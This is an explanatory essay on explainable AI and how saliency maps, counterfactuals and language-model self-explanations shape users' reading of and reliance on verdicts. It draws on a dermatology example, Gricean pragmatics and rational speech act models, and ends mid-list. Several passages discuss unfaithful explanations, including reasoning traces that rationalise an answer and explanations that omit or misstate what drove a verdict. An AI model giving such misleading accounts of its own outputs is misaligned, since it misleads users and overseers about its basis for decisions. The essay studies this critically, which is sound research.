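# How explanations of AI outputs shape users' interpretation of the verdict

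## What a user can read from a verdict and its explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many systems in lending, hiring and medicine run on statistical models too complex for anyone to follow from input to output, so developers attach explanations, such as a list of factors, a coloured overlay on an image or a paragraph of text. The practice goes back at least to MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s that could show which of its rules had led to a diagnosis. Here, a "verdict" is the output a user has to act on, whether a classification, score, recommendation or answer, and an "explanation" is whatever the user sees as the reason for it. An explanation can change what users think the verdict means, how much they believe it and what they expect from the system next time.

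In a hypothetical case, a dermatologist photographs a mole and runs the picture through a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. The program outputs "malignant" and displays a copy of the photograph with the mole's border highlighted in red. The border is ragged, a textbook warning sign for melanoma, so the highlighting makes sense to her. But the output also depended partly on a small ruler in the photograph, and nothing on the screen shows this.

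Real classifiers do pick up such cues. Clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers in the training photographs are associated with cancer regardless of how the lesion looks (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026, *CAMEO*). *CAMEO* also cites earlier experiments in which classifiers stayed accurate after researchers had removed the lesion from the picture. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) reports that Nauta and colleagues found that their classifier based its benign verdicts partly on coloured patches in the photographs. When they pasted patches into images of malignant lesions, misdiagnoses rose. In *ICON decomposition* (2026), researchers added a fake microscope artifact to a chosen share of melanoma images, and how much the trained models relied on it varied with that share.

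### Three readings of one screen

The dermatologist can draw three separate conclusions from her screen. One is about what the verdict claims, and on what grounds. The program computes a score and displays "malignant" when the score passes a threshold that somebody chose, but the label looks like a statement about tissue. With the overlay, she reads it as "malignant because the border is irregular", a medical reason that she could check or put in a referral letter. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from lending to distinguish why the system denied me credit from why I am not creditworthy. Similarly, the overlay at best answers a question about the software, but she could easily take it for an answer about the mole.

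The dermatologist may also judge how likely this verdict is to be right. A ragged border is evidence of melanoma, so her confidence goes up. If she had known about the ruler, it should have gone up less. Someone put the ruler there because the lesion looked worrying. If she did so herself, the verdict partly reflects her own suspicion, and she counts the same evidence twice.

Her opinion of the system may also change. The overlay suggests that the program responds to the same features as a dermatologist, and she will carry that impression to the next photograph, even if it has no ruler in it. The system's perceived reliability (how often she believes it is right) can then diverge from how often it is right. Its actual accuracy also depends on whose photographs it is given. A baseline classifier that Attia and Mukherjee trained was right on 84.8% of test images from the same collection as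 its training data, and on 64.0% of a separate set showing darker skin.

The dermatologist infers these conclusions, none of which are written on the screen, by assuming that the overlay contains what is relevant, much as she would assume of a colleague's remark. The philosopher Paul Grice described relevance as one of the maxims of conversation.

Questionnaires suggest that explanations can raise users' belief in a system with or without clearly raising their belief in its outputs. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated a chatbot that made claims about data. Those who saw program code or citations with the claims rated its accuracy and overall reliability higher than those who saw no explanation. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), visual explanations significantly raised ratings of reliability, but the small rise in ratings of accuracy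 could have been chance. These ratings separate the two beliefs only loosely, since a respondent may answer a question about "accuracy" with the whole system in mind.

### Kinds of explanation

The overlay in the invented case is a feature attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the verdict. On an image or a text, the scores form a saliency map. One common way to compute it is to measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simpler model's weights serve as the explanation. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses an idea from game theory. It adds a feature to every possible combination of the other features, records how far the output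 moves each time, and takes a weighted average. There are usually too many combinations to try, so in practice the software samples them. Martens and colleagues note that, as a result, two runs on the same model and data with different random seeds can produce different lists of important features.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the verdict. An algorithm searches for changes, preferably small ones, that flip the output. For a loan, it might find that an income above $3,000 would have led to approval. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, and somebody decides which one the user sees. For the mole, either a smoother border or an empty frame around the lesion might have changed the verdict to "benign". Martens and colleagues imagine a lender who tells a rejected applicant about income, job tenure and loan size, but not that the system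 would have approved her if she had been a man.

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches are all post hoc: a separate algorithm produces the explanation once the verdict exists. Language models add a form of post hoc explanation that needs no separate algorithm, the self-explanation, in which the model generates an account in words of why it gave an answer. A user gets one by asking. How loose the tie to the original answer can be is plain from a prompt printed in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). It supplies a problem and a predicted answer and instructs the model to explain, within 250 words, why that answer is correct. The wording leaves no room for the answer being wrong. (Another prompt in the same work asks for reasons on both sides.)

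Reasoning models are language models that generate intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Because the trace comes first, readers naturally take it as a record of how the model reached the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that contribute to the computation from traces that mainly rationalise its result. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers who use traces as evidence of reasoning should test whether the traces represent the model's decision process, and report what they find.

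Users of a commercial chatbot may never see the trace. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that the visible thinking text from its Claude models is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and that many of the models return no thinking text by default. An earlier documentation page, *extended thinking*, gave preventing misuse as a reason for summarising. Summarising is another step at which information can be lost, because the summary may omit a sentence in the trace that mattered to the answer.

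### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) set out the usual definitions of two easily confused properties of explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, the only one of the two that describes the model, is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output.

The red border is a plausible explanation but only partly faithful. The border did count towards the verdict, but the missing ruler misleads the dermatologist. Ordinary engineering could produce such a picture without anyone intending to deceive. Attia and Mukherjee found that rulers lit up consistently in their own maps because one of their methods responds strongly to sharp edges, so they blanked out the corner of each map where the ruler usually lies. This was reasonable because they were preparing training data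 and wanted to locate the lesion. In a product for clinicians, the same step would hide the ruler from the user while the model still relied on it. Martens and colleagues give a cruder case, in which a credit explanation cites employment stability even though the model does not use it.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that research on language models had come to favour plausible self-explanations over faithful ones, partly because most evaluations checked whether the explanation met human expectations. The paper predates most of today's reasoning models, but the definitions of plausibility and faithfulness have barely changed since.

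A faithful explanation can also fail to convince. If the overlay had highlighted the ruler, the dermatologist might have thought the software was broken, though she would have learned more from that overlay. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined text classifiers built in two parts, a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that receives only those words and gives the verdict. Researchers accepted the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because they were provably the predictor's only input. But the selector can determine the verdict itself and encode it in the choice of words, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one class and the end for another. The highlight is then faithful by the accepted definition but meaningless to the reader, who sees apparently random words and loses trust in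 a verdict that may have been sound.

To see whether this could happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess the verdict from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it guessed correctly 69.1% of the time for one highlighting model and 54.2% for another. They conclude only that the positions carry information about the verdict and that the predictor could use it.

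Users cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, and researchers have trouble too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. In the 3,000 skin images that Attia and Mukherjee analysed, about a quarter of the saliency maps shifted markedly under noise too faint for a person to see. Roughly half had more than 40% of their highlighting near the edge of the photograph, away from the lesion. A user cannot tell from such a map alone whether the fault lies in the model or in the map.

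### Trust, reliance and the two kinds of error

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, from reliance, which is whether people act on that party's advice. The two need not go together. A nurse may distrust a system that her hospital requires her to follow, and a user may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on advice appropriately. Judging that requires knowing whether the advice was right, because overreliance is acting on a wrong verdict and underreliance is rejecting a right one. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), appropriate reliance requires avoiding both.

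In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices in used-car listings were reasonable or too high, and showed everyone a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. They chose the listings so that the model was right exactly 75% of the time. The table gives shares of all decisions in two of the four groups, each with 60 people. The first group in the table saw only the verdict, and the second also saw a written explanation.

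| | User accepts the verdict | User rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict is right | Correct decision: 50.8% → 53.9% | Underreliance: 24.2% → 21.1% |
| Verdict is wrong | Overreliance: 14.1% → 15.0% | Correct decision: 10.9% → 10.0% |

With explanations, people accepted more verdicts, both right and wrong. Acceptance of right verdicts rose from about 68% to 72%, and acceptance of wrong ones from about 56% to 60%. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 63.9%, but a gain of two points between groups of this size could be noise. When Mishra and colleagues pooled all four groups, explanations did improve decisions on their pre-registered test, but they again found no sign that the extra acceptance favoured right verdicts over wrong ones.

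The score still improved because most of the verdicts were right, so more trust in them led to more correct decisions. If *p* is the share of verdicts that are right, and an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong verdicts alike by *d* percentage points, the share of correct decisions changes by *pd* − (1 − *p*)*d*, or (2*p* − 1)*d*. With *p* at 0.75 and *d* at 4, that is a gain of 2 points, close to the gain in the experiment. If the system is right half the time, the share doesn't change, and if it is right 40% of the time, the share falls by 0.8 points. A participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, compared with 66.9% for the best group.

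Whether greater acceptance helps also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong verdict does *k* times the harm of rejecting a right one, raising acceptance equally for right and wrong verdicts helps only while the accuracy *p* is greater than *k*(1 − *p*). At 75% accuracy, *k* must be below 3. When software labels a mole "benign", wrongly accepting the verdict can leave a melanoma untreated and wrongly rejecting it can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and few dermatologists would consider the first error less than three times as harmful as the second.

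Aiming for less trust in general is no safer. In the question-answering teams studied in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct advice from an AI system, and the system misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Trusting the system less in every case would have reduced the second error rate but might have raised the first, which was already larger.

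The two-by-two table, however, compares the verdict only with the user's final decision, not with what she thought beforehand. If she had already reached the same conclusion, she is counted as accepting the verdict even though she didn't rely on it. For example, the dermatologist who laid down the ruler because she already suspected melanoma would be counted this way whatever she thought of the red border. That is why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide both before and after seeing the advice, so that the researchers could look at the cases where person and system disagreed. Mishra and colleagues showed the listing and verdict together, so their percentages don't separate people who were influenced by the verdict from those who would have agreed with it anyway, although the comparison between randomly assigned groups is still valid.

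## The argument that explaining a verdict is communication

The dermatologist reads more into the red border than the picture contains, and several philosophers have argued that listeners do this with all explanations. On their pragmatic view, an explanation is something one party gives another, usually in answer to a "why" question, and judging whether it is good requires knowing who is asking and what they need.

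Bas van Fraassen, who set out a version of the view in 1980, pointed out that the wording of a "why" question usually leaves part of it open. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it and nobody else did, or why he chose the apple over other food. "Why malignant?" could likewise mean why this mole and not the one beside it, or why the program produced that label. The interests of the person asking also matter. Van Fraassen borrowed an example of a death on the road, which a physician attributes to haemorrhage, a barrister to a negligent driver, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning, and all four can be right. In a 1983 book, Peter Achinstein described explaining as saying something with the intention of making a matter understandable. The role of intention in this account is a problem when software produces the explanation.

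According to Grice, listeners take more than relevance for granted in conversation. Under his cooperative principle, people fit what they say to the purpose and stage of the conversation. He detailed this principle in four groups of maxims, and the table applies each group to the red border.

| Maxim | What a cooperative speaker does | What the dermatologist assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Says only what she believes and has evidence for | The border did affect the verdict |
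| Quantity | Gives as much information as the purpose requires, and no more | Everything important is highlighted |
| Relation | Keeps to what is relevant | The highlighted region bears on the diagnosis |
| Manner | Is clear, brief and orderly | Stronger colour means stronger influence |

An implicature is something a listener infers beyond the literal content by assuming that the speaker is cooperative. *Rationality, Cooperation and Conversational Implicature* describes how some implicatures arise when a speaker seems to break a maxim, as in irony, and the listener looks for a further message that would explain it. Others arise when the speaker seems to be following the maxims, and the listener draws conclusions from what the speaker left out.

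In 1990 the psychologist Denis Hilton argued that explanations are conversations and should therefore follow Grice's maxims. Miller (2017) brought this claim to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, as part of a survey of social science research on explanation. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller wrote with colleagues, adds that explanations need not be verbal and that visual ones should have similar properties, which extends the argument to saliency maps.

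The maxims also apply to choosing what to leave unexplained. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), explaining something people already understand can wrongly signal that they may not understand it. A caption telling a dermatologist that ragged borders are a warning sign might make her wonder what she has missed.

Developers have since written the maxims into their software. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) includes them in the prompt used to present explanations to students as feedback, with an instruction not to say things "that you believe to be false". The prompt governs only the presentation, so if the findings of the underlying explanation are wrong, a clear, brief and relevant paragraph will still pass the mistake on.

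### From a red border to "nothing else mattered"

The dermatologist's main inference can be spelled out in five steps.

1. The overlay highlights the border. Taken literally, this means only that the border contributed to the verdict, which is true.
2. She assumes that the source of the overlay is cooperative, so the overlay contains what she needs in order to judge the verdict.
3. If the ruler had contributed, she would need to know, because the verdict would then be weaker evidence of cancer.
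4. Colouring the ruler as well would have been easy, and software with access to the classifier should have been able to detect its influence.
5. The ruler has no colour on it, so she concludes that it didn't contribute. The same goes for everything else in the photograph, so nothing but the border mattered.

Her conclusion is false even though the overlay is literally true. A caption such as "other parts of the image may also have contributed" would block the inference without contradicting the picture. Being cancellable in this way is one of the usual signs of an implicature. She might instead conclude only that nothing else mattered much, since a cooperative speaker leaves out trivial detail. If she knew the developers had blanked out the corners of the map, step 4 would fail and she could conclude nothing about a ruler lying there.

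### What makes an explanation good

If explaining is communication, an explanation should be judged by what it does for the person who receives it. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, use this idea to define explainability in medical AI. They hold that an explanation conveys information to help an audience understand something, and that understanding is the ability to draw relevant inferences. On this view, someone who has memorised a textbook on computers doesn't understand them if she can't work out that hers stopped because the hard disk broke. A model or a single prediction is then explainable to the extent that a particular explainer can give a particular audience the information it needs to draw the inferences required for the purpose at hand.

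What an explanation should include depends heavily on its purpose. Nyrup and Robinson cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis whose users did not care about the cause of the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. They wanted to know what data the model used, how the developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. A feature attribution would have given these clinicians little of that information. Similarly, the red border might help the dermatologist write a referral letter, but it would not help a hospital find out whether the classifier works on photographs without rulers.

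Researchers in human-computer interaction have also drawn on speech act theory, which holds that a promise or an apology succeeds only under certain conditions, called felicity conditions. The conditions proposed for explanations of AI include being intelligible, trustworthy and useful to the user. They make a convenient checklist, but while the dermatologist can tell that the overlay is intelligible and probably that it is useful, she can't tell whether it is trustworthy.

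The most exact account comes from Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, who are writing about explanation in general and not about AI. They start from the assumption that "this happened because of that" is true only if the one thing actually helped to cause the other. To this they add the rational speech act model, in which a listener reasons about why a speaker chose these words over the alternatives. A good explanation is one that helps the listener to act well:

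Goodness(*m*, *M*, *u*) = Σₐ π_L(*a* | *m*) · *R*(*a*, *M*, *u*) − Σₐ π_Prior(*a* | *m*) · *R*(*a*, *M*, *u*)

Here *m* is the explanation, *M* is the true causal structure, and *u* is the background circumstances. *R* is the reward for taking action *a* in that situation. π_L is the probability that the listener chooses *a* after hearing the explanation and reasoning about why the speaker gave it, and π_Prior is the probability that he would have chosen *a* based on his earlier beliefs. Goodness is therefore the listener's expected reward with the explanation minus his expected reward without it. If goodness is negative, giving no explanation would have been better.

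In one of their examples, Bob arrives late to a meeting and finds Charlie cross with him. Bob also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, so that he can decide whether to apologise for both things or only for being late. Alice has time to name one cause and answers, "Because you were late." Bob already knew he was late, so he learns nothing from the literal content. But Alice would have helped him more by mentioning the birthday if it had mattered as well, so he infers that it didn't. The right apology is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, and Bob starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. Alice's answer raises his expected reward from 0 to 1, so the goodness of her explanation is 1.

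The dermatologist's reasoning about the ruler has the same form. Suppose she is choosing between relying on the verdict and examining the mole as if she had never seen the verdict, with the same payoffs and even odds that the ruler mattered. The overlay shows only the border, so she infers that the ruler had no influence and relies on the verdict. But the ruler did have an influence, so she gets −1, and the goodness of the explanation is −1. A reader who took the overlay literally would still have had an expected payoff of 0, so all of the harm comes from the implicature.

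Harding and colleagues assume in their examples that the speaker knows the causal facts and wants only to help, and they leave other cases to future work. These assumptions hold for Alice, but neither can safely be made about a saliency map. The map can still be scored under their definition, but the definition gives no reason to expect a positive score.

It also separates how informative an explanation is from how useful it is. In another example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour whose own roof is thatched asks why. Naming either the thatch or the drought would rule out one of the four causal structures he considers possible. But only the thatch bears on whether he should replace his roof, so it is the more useful answer for him.

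This emphasis on causes addresses an objection that Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised against the pragmatic view in 1987. They argued that van Fraassen had put no limit on what counts as relevant, so a suitably contrived notion of relevance would let anything explain anything else. Harding and colleagues reply that the physician, the barrister and the others are all citing parts of one causal story, and that the best part to cite depends on what the listener has to decide. Nyrup and Robinson's definition doesn't require an explanation to cite causes. Any limits on the kind of information it can contain come from the understanding that the audience needs.

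### What the verdict means

These accounts all assume that the user knows what the verdict means. Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask in *Making AI Intelligible* what gives an AI output its meaning. In their main example, a bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. The bank offers to show her the network's ten layers and roughly 150,000 connections, but nothing in them makes 550 a statement about creditworthiness. With different training data, the same starting network could have sorted people by political affiliation or favourite films.

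Cappelen and Dever argue that programmers don't decide what a program's output means. In their example, the programmer of a mole-checking app makes it print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" in place of a malignancy figure. If the programmer's choice settled the meaning, the app would now be legal software, which is implausible.

They propose instead that training fixes the meaning. SmartCredit's "high risk" is about high risk because people labelled past cases as high or low risk and the training procedure rewarded the network for matching their labels. The idea adapts Saul Kripke's theory of names, on which "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because of a chain of uses leading back to the original naming, even if the speaker has false beliefs about him. Much of what the output means then depends on how people produced the labels. If a programmer invents extra cases and labels them by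 her own judgement, the output may be about who is likely to default, or only about who she thinks is likely to default. A skin classifier's "malignant" might mean something closer to "cancerous" if the labels came from biopsies, and to "looks cancerous to a dermatologist" if they came from doctors' opinions.

On this theory, training has already settled what the verdict means, but an explanation can still change what the user takes it to mean. If the bank tells Lucie that she is high risk because of missed payments, she will take the verdict to mean that she has failed to pay before and may do so again. If the bank cites her postcode, "high risk" will look more like a statement about her neighbours, some of whom have defaulted. She could contest the first verdict by correcting an error in her payment history, but to contest the second she would need to argue that the bank should not judge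 her by where she lives. The postcode may also make her suspect discrimination. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) lists zip codes among the proxy variables through which a model can treat a group unfairly without using group membership directly.

Cappelen and Dever also argue, more contentiously, that explaining a model's outputs does not require knowledge of its internal computation, because people have always explained their decisions without knowing anything about the neural networks in their heads. They suspect that such knowledge is irrelevant too. It is plausibly unnecessary, since the bank could find out whether Lucie's postcode affected her score by changing the postcode and running the model again. But looking inside the network could still help, because it might reveal an influence that the bank had not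 thought to test for.

### An explanation with no speaker

The most serious objection to the pragmatic view of AI explanations is that implicatures need a speaker who means something. A saliency method has no beliefs about what the dermatologist needs and no intention to leave anything out. So step 2 of her reasoning is false and, according to this objection, the overlay implicates nothing.

One answer is to look for a human speaker behind the software. Cappelen and Dever write a dialogue between a philosopher and Alfred, a sceptical engineer who thinks programs don't literally say things. When a doctor reports that the app has called a mole malignant, Alfred suggests first that the doctor is speaking, then that the programmer is. Neither suggestion fits the red border well, because the dermatologist is its reader and the programmer has never seen this mole. But by choosing to show users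 a coloured map as the reason for a verdict, the developers conveyed a general message that the coloured regions are the ones that matter. They can be held accountable for that message when it turns out to be false.

Alfred later stops appealing to meaning and treats outputs only as causes of behavior. On this view, a pedestrian detector's beep only has to make the driver swerve, whatever the driver believes. That account may work for a beep, but it describes explanations poorly. If the developers wanted only to make the dermatologist order a biopsy, the word "malignant" would be enough. They add the overlay to give her information to weigh.

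Another answer is to define explanation without mentioning intentions. Nyrup and Robinson allow the explainer to be a fully automated generator, because they focus on which inferences the audience can draw. Older work on text generation supports a similar view. *Rationality, Cooperation and Conversational Implicature* reports an argument by Dale and Reiter that any well-designed system will follow Grice's maxims without representing them, since it will produce only true and relevant statements that serve its communicative goals as clearly as possible. A reader could safely reason about such a system as if it were a cooperative speaker. A saliency method is different because it picks out pixels by their effect on the output, regardless of what the reader needs to know.

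The objection weakens the dermatologist's justification for her inference. A colleague's silence about the ruler is evidence that it didn't matter, because the colleague would otherwise have mentioned it, but an uncoloured area on a map is such evidence only if the method reliably marks everything that matters. The objection doesn't show that she won't make the inference, though, since she may never ask whether anyone intended it. Experiments are needed to find out whether users reason this way.

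The missing speaker is even easier to overlook when a language model explains its own output, because the explanation is fluent and answers the question the user typed. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such texts are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process behind the output. But under Nyrup and Robinson's definition, a self-explanation could count as an explanation if it enabled the right inferences. Researchers can study how people use these texts without settling whether they are explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior* (2026), for instance, builds its test questions around the four maxims.

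### Whether a model has reasons

People who explain their decisions usually give their reasons, and users may expect the same from an AI system. Baum and colleagues argue that responsible decisions often require explanations of this kind. They imagine Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman whom a hiring system ranks last. If Herbert follows the ranking without knowing the reasons for it, it is hard to hold him responsible for the result. He needs an explanation most when he disagrees with the system. For example, he might have information that the system lacks, and combining it with what the system used would show that the recommendation is terrible. He can't combine the two unless he learns what the system relied on.

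Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the idea that explanation methods show a model's reasons, a view he attributes to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues. Graff argues that neither of the two main philosophical accounts of a person's reasons applies to AI models. The first identifies reasons with inner states that cause or dispose a person to act, but it is unclear how an opaque model's states could amount to treating something as counting in favour of a verdict. The second holds that to give someone's reasons is to show the decision in a good light from that person's point of view. This assumes a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns, which a classifier does not have. Graff concludes that these methods' outputs are better thought of as causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may create false expectations and possibly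 over-reliance.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "reason", which can mean a consideration in favour of something or a motive for doing it. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the ambiguity with a tax on sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity counts in favour of the tax, but a government might pass it because legislators own shares in bottled-water companies. A ragged border is a reason to suspect melanoma in the first sense, whatever went on in the classifier. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that explanation methods can supply public justificatory reasons for an opaque system's outputs, and points out that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even in science done entirely by people. This argument is compatible with Graff's point that the classifier has no motives.

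However, Herbert needs more than a justification. A consideration that supports the ranking is little help to him if the system's output depended on something else, just as the red border gives the dermatologist a sound medical reason but leaves out the ruler's influence. He needs to know what influenced the output, and he could learn that from a faithful causal explanation without assuming that the system has reasons of its own.

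Defenders of reason-giving explanations sometimes argue that people should accept simplified reasons from machines because they accept them from each other, and human decisions are just as opaque as algorithmic ones. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the comparison because human reasons can be regulative, meaning that giving a reason leads people to keep their later decisions consistent with it. A doctor who tells a colleague that she goes by the border has some incentive to do so next time, but displaying an overlay does not change the classifier's weights.

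Even if Graff is right about what models have, users may still read explanations as reasons, and the warning about false expectations makes sense only if some do. Calling the overlay a "causal explanation" would probably not stop the dermatologist from concluding that the ruler was irrelevant, because a list of causes can seem as complete as a list of reasons. Telling her what the overlay leaves out would address that conclusion directly.

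## Formal models of what listeners infer

Whether the dermatologist should conclude that the ruler played no part depends on how likely the tool was to show it if it had mattered. The rational speech act model, on which Harding and colleagues base their measure of a good explanation, expresses this inference as a calculation. Feng and Tan apply the model to explanation software in *Pragmatic AI Explanations*.

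### The rational speech act model

The model has three imaginary participants. The literal listener, L0, takes a message at face value, ruling out every state of the world in which it is false and leaving the relative odds of the others unchanged. The speaker, S0, knows the true state and favours messages that would make L0 more confident of it. The pragmatic listener, L1, considers how likely such a speaker would be to choose this message in each state.

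P_L0(*w* | *x*) ∝ [*x* is true in *w*] · P(*w*)

P_S0(*x* | *w*) ∝ exp(α · ln P_L0(*w* | *x*))

P_L1(*w* | *x*) ∝ P_S0(*x* | *w*) · P(*w*)

Here *w* is a state of the world, *x* is a message, and P(*w*) is how probable the listener thought the state was before hearing the message. The bracket equals 1 if the message is true in that state and 0 if not. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The speaker's rationality is α, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks the most informative message.

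Even L0, the literal listener, can learn things that nobody stated. In an example from Harding and colleagues, Alice returns from a work trip with a tan, and when Bob asks why, she says she was in Rome. If Bob takes her literally, he can infer that it was sunny there, because otherwise Rome could not have caused the tan. But he learns nothing about whether she also went to a tanning salon. He has grounds to think she probably didn't only if he considers why she mentioned Rome and not the salon.

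For the mole, suppose the classifier used only the border in state 1, and the border and the ruler in state 2. The dermatologist considers the two states equally likely, and α is 1. The tool can highlight the border alone, which is a true message in both states, or the border and the ruler, which is true only in state 2.

A literal listener who sees only the border highlighted stays at 50/50. If he saw both the border and the ruler highlighted, he would be certain of state 2. With α at 1, the speaker chooses each message in proportion to how confident it would make him in the true state. In state 1, "border" is her only true message, so she always chooses it. In state 2, "border" would give him a confidence of 0.5 and "border and ruler" a confidence of 1, so she chooses "border" one time in three.

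| | Speaker chooses "border" | Speaker chooses "border and ruler" |
|---|---|---|
| State 1: border only | 1 | 0 |
| State 2: border and ruler | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The pragmatic listener compares the two entries in the "border" column. Her probability for state 1 is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 75%. If the speaker were more rational, leaving out the ruler would be stronger evidence for state 1. With α at 4 the probability is 94%, and it approaches certainty as α grows, which is why Bob could be sure about the forgotten birthday in the previous section's example. Effort can weaken the inference. Harding and colleagues let the speaker subtract a penalty for each message, and if the penalty for mentioning the ruler were high enough to make her equally likely to choose either message in state 2, the dermatologist's probability for state 1 would fall to 67%.

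Now suppose that the tool always prints only its top feature, and that the border is the top feature whether or not the ruler mattered. The tool then prints "border" with probability 1 in both states, so the correct probability that the ruler had no influence is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, which is where the dermatologist started. If she treats this tool as a cooperative speaker, she is 25 percentage points too confident that the ruler had no influence, although her reasoning about such a speaker is correct.

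She may not know which kind of tool she has. If she thinks it is equally likely to be a cooperative speaker or a top-feature printer, the probability of "border" in state 2 is 2/3, halfway between 1/3 and 1, and her figure should be 60%. Her figure should also be 60% if the tool is fully cooperative but fails to detect the ruler's influence half the time.

### Explanation software as a speaker

Feng and Tan argue that existing explanation methods resemble S0. The methods select information for someone who will take it literally, and do not model how a listener like L1 will interpret the selection. A pragmatic speaker, S1, would choose messages by their effect on L1:

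P_S1(*x* | *w*) ∝ exp(α · ln P_L1(*w* | *x*))

In state 2 of the example, S1 calculates that "border" alone would leave the dermatologist only 25% confident of the truth. S1 therefore highlights the ruler four times in five, compared with two times in three for S0. Feng and Tan stress that their claim is about how the methods work, since S0 will sometimes produce the same explanation as S1. The comparison with S0 is loose, and it rather overrates a tool that prints only its top feature, because S0 at least prefers the message that gives a literal listener more information.

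Feng and Tan use colour as an example of an unexamined assumption about listeners. Displays of LIME scores often use blue for parts of the input that counted towards the verdict and red for parts that counted against it, with darker shades for stronger effects. Under that scheme, the dermatologist's red border would count against "malignant". The scheme works only for users who can distinguish the colours, know the convention and read the shades as numbers. Feng and Tan propose showing different colour schemes to different users, recording their responses and using these to choose a scheme for each person.

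Feng and Tan also criticise a common way of collecting training data, in which people highlight the words that justify a label. These annotators explain as one human to another, but the reader will know that the explanation came from a machine and may interpret it differently. Feng and Tan suggest that annotators should instead play the part of an AI system addressing someone who knows it is an AI. They also consider letting users believe that a human is explaining, but reject this because of the damage it would do when users found out.

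Both proposals need data about actual listeners, and the paper reports no experiment. The 75% in the example is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from certain assumptions, and real users might reason differently.

### Comparing an explanation with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed and tested one such alternative. Their theory is that people start by projecting their own beliefs onto the AI system, so they expect it to classify an image as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and they shift towards the answer whose map it resembles more. In symbols, the user's belief that the system chose class *c* for image *x*, given the map *e*, is

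P(*c* | *e*, *x*) ∝ p(*e* | *c*, *x*) · P(*c* | *x*)

p(*e* | *c*, *x*) = λ · exp(−λ · (1 − similarity))

The similarity score compares the displayed map with the one the user would draw for *c*, and λ sets how quickly support for a class falls as the maps diverge. The first formula has the same form as the pragmatic listener's, but with the user's own habits in place of the helpful speaker.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user sees a picture of a toaster and is 73% sure that the system labelled it "toaster" and not "quill". The saliency map scores 0.4 higher on the similarity scale against her idea of a "quill" map than against her idea of a "toaster" map. If λ is 5, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4, and her belief in "quill" rises from 27% to 73%. A map that resembled both equally would leave her belief in "quill" at 27%.

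Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs and ResNet-50, an image classifier that had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given. One label was correct, and the other was the classifier's wrong answer or, if it had been right, a class it tended to confuse with the correct one. A control group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and 46 others also saw saliency maps. In a separate experiment, 65 people outlined the region that mattered for the correct label and 72 did so for the wrong one. The formula used the control group's answers as the starting beliefs and the averaged outlines as the maps users would draw, which left λ as the only parameter to fit.

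The researchers registered six hypotheses in advance, and the results supported all of them:

1. Without explanations, people expect the classifier to be right. They chose the correct label in 73% of trials.
2. Explanations help people predict the classifier more when it is wrong than when it is right. Accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points on its mistakes and fell by about 3 on its correct answers.
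3. The theory reproduces this pattern, although the formula contains no information about which answers were mistakes.
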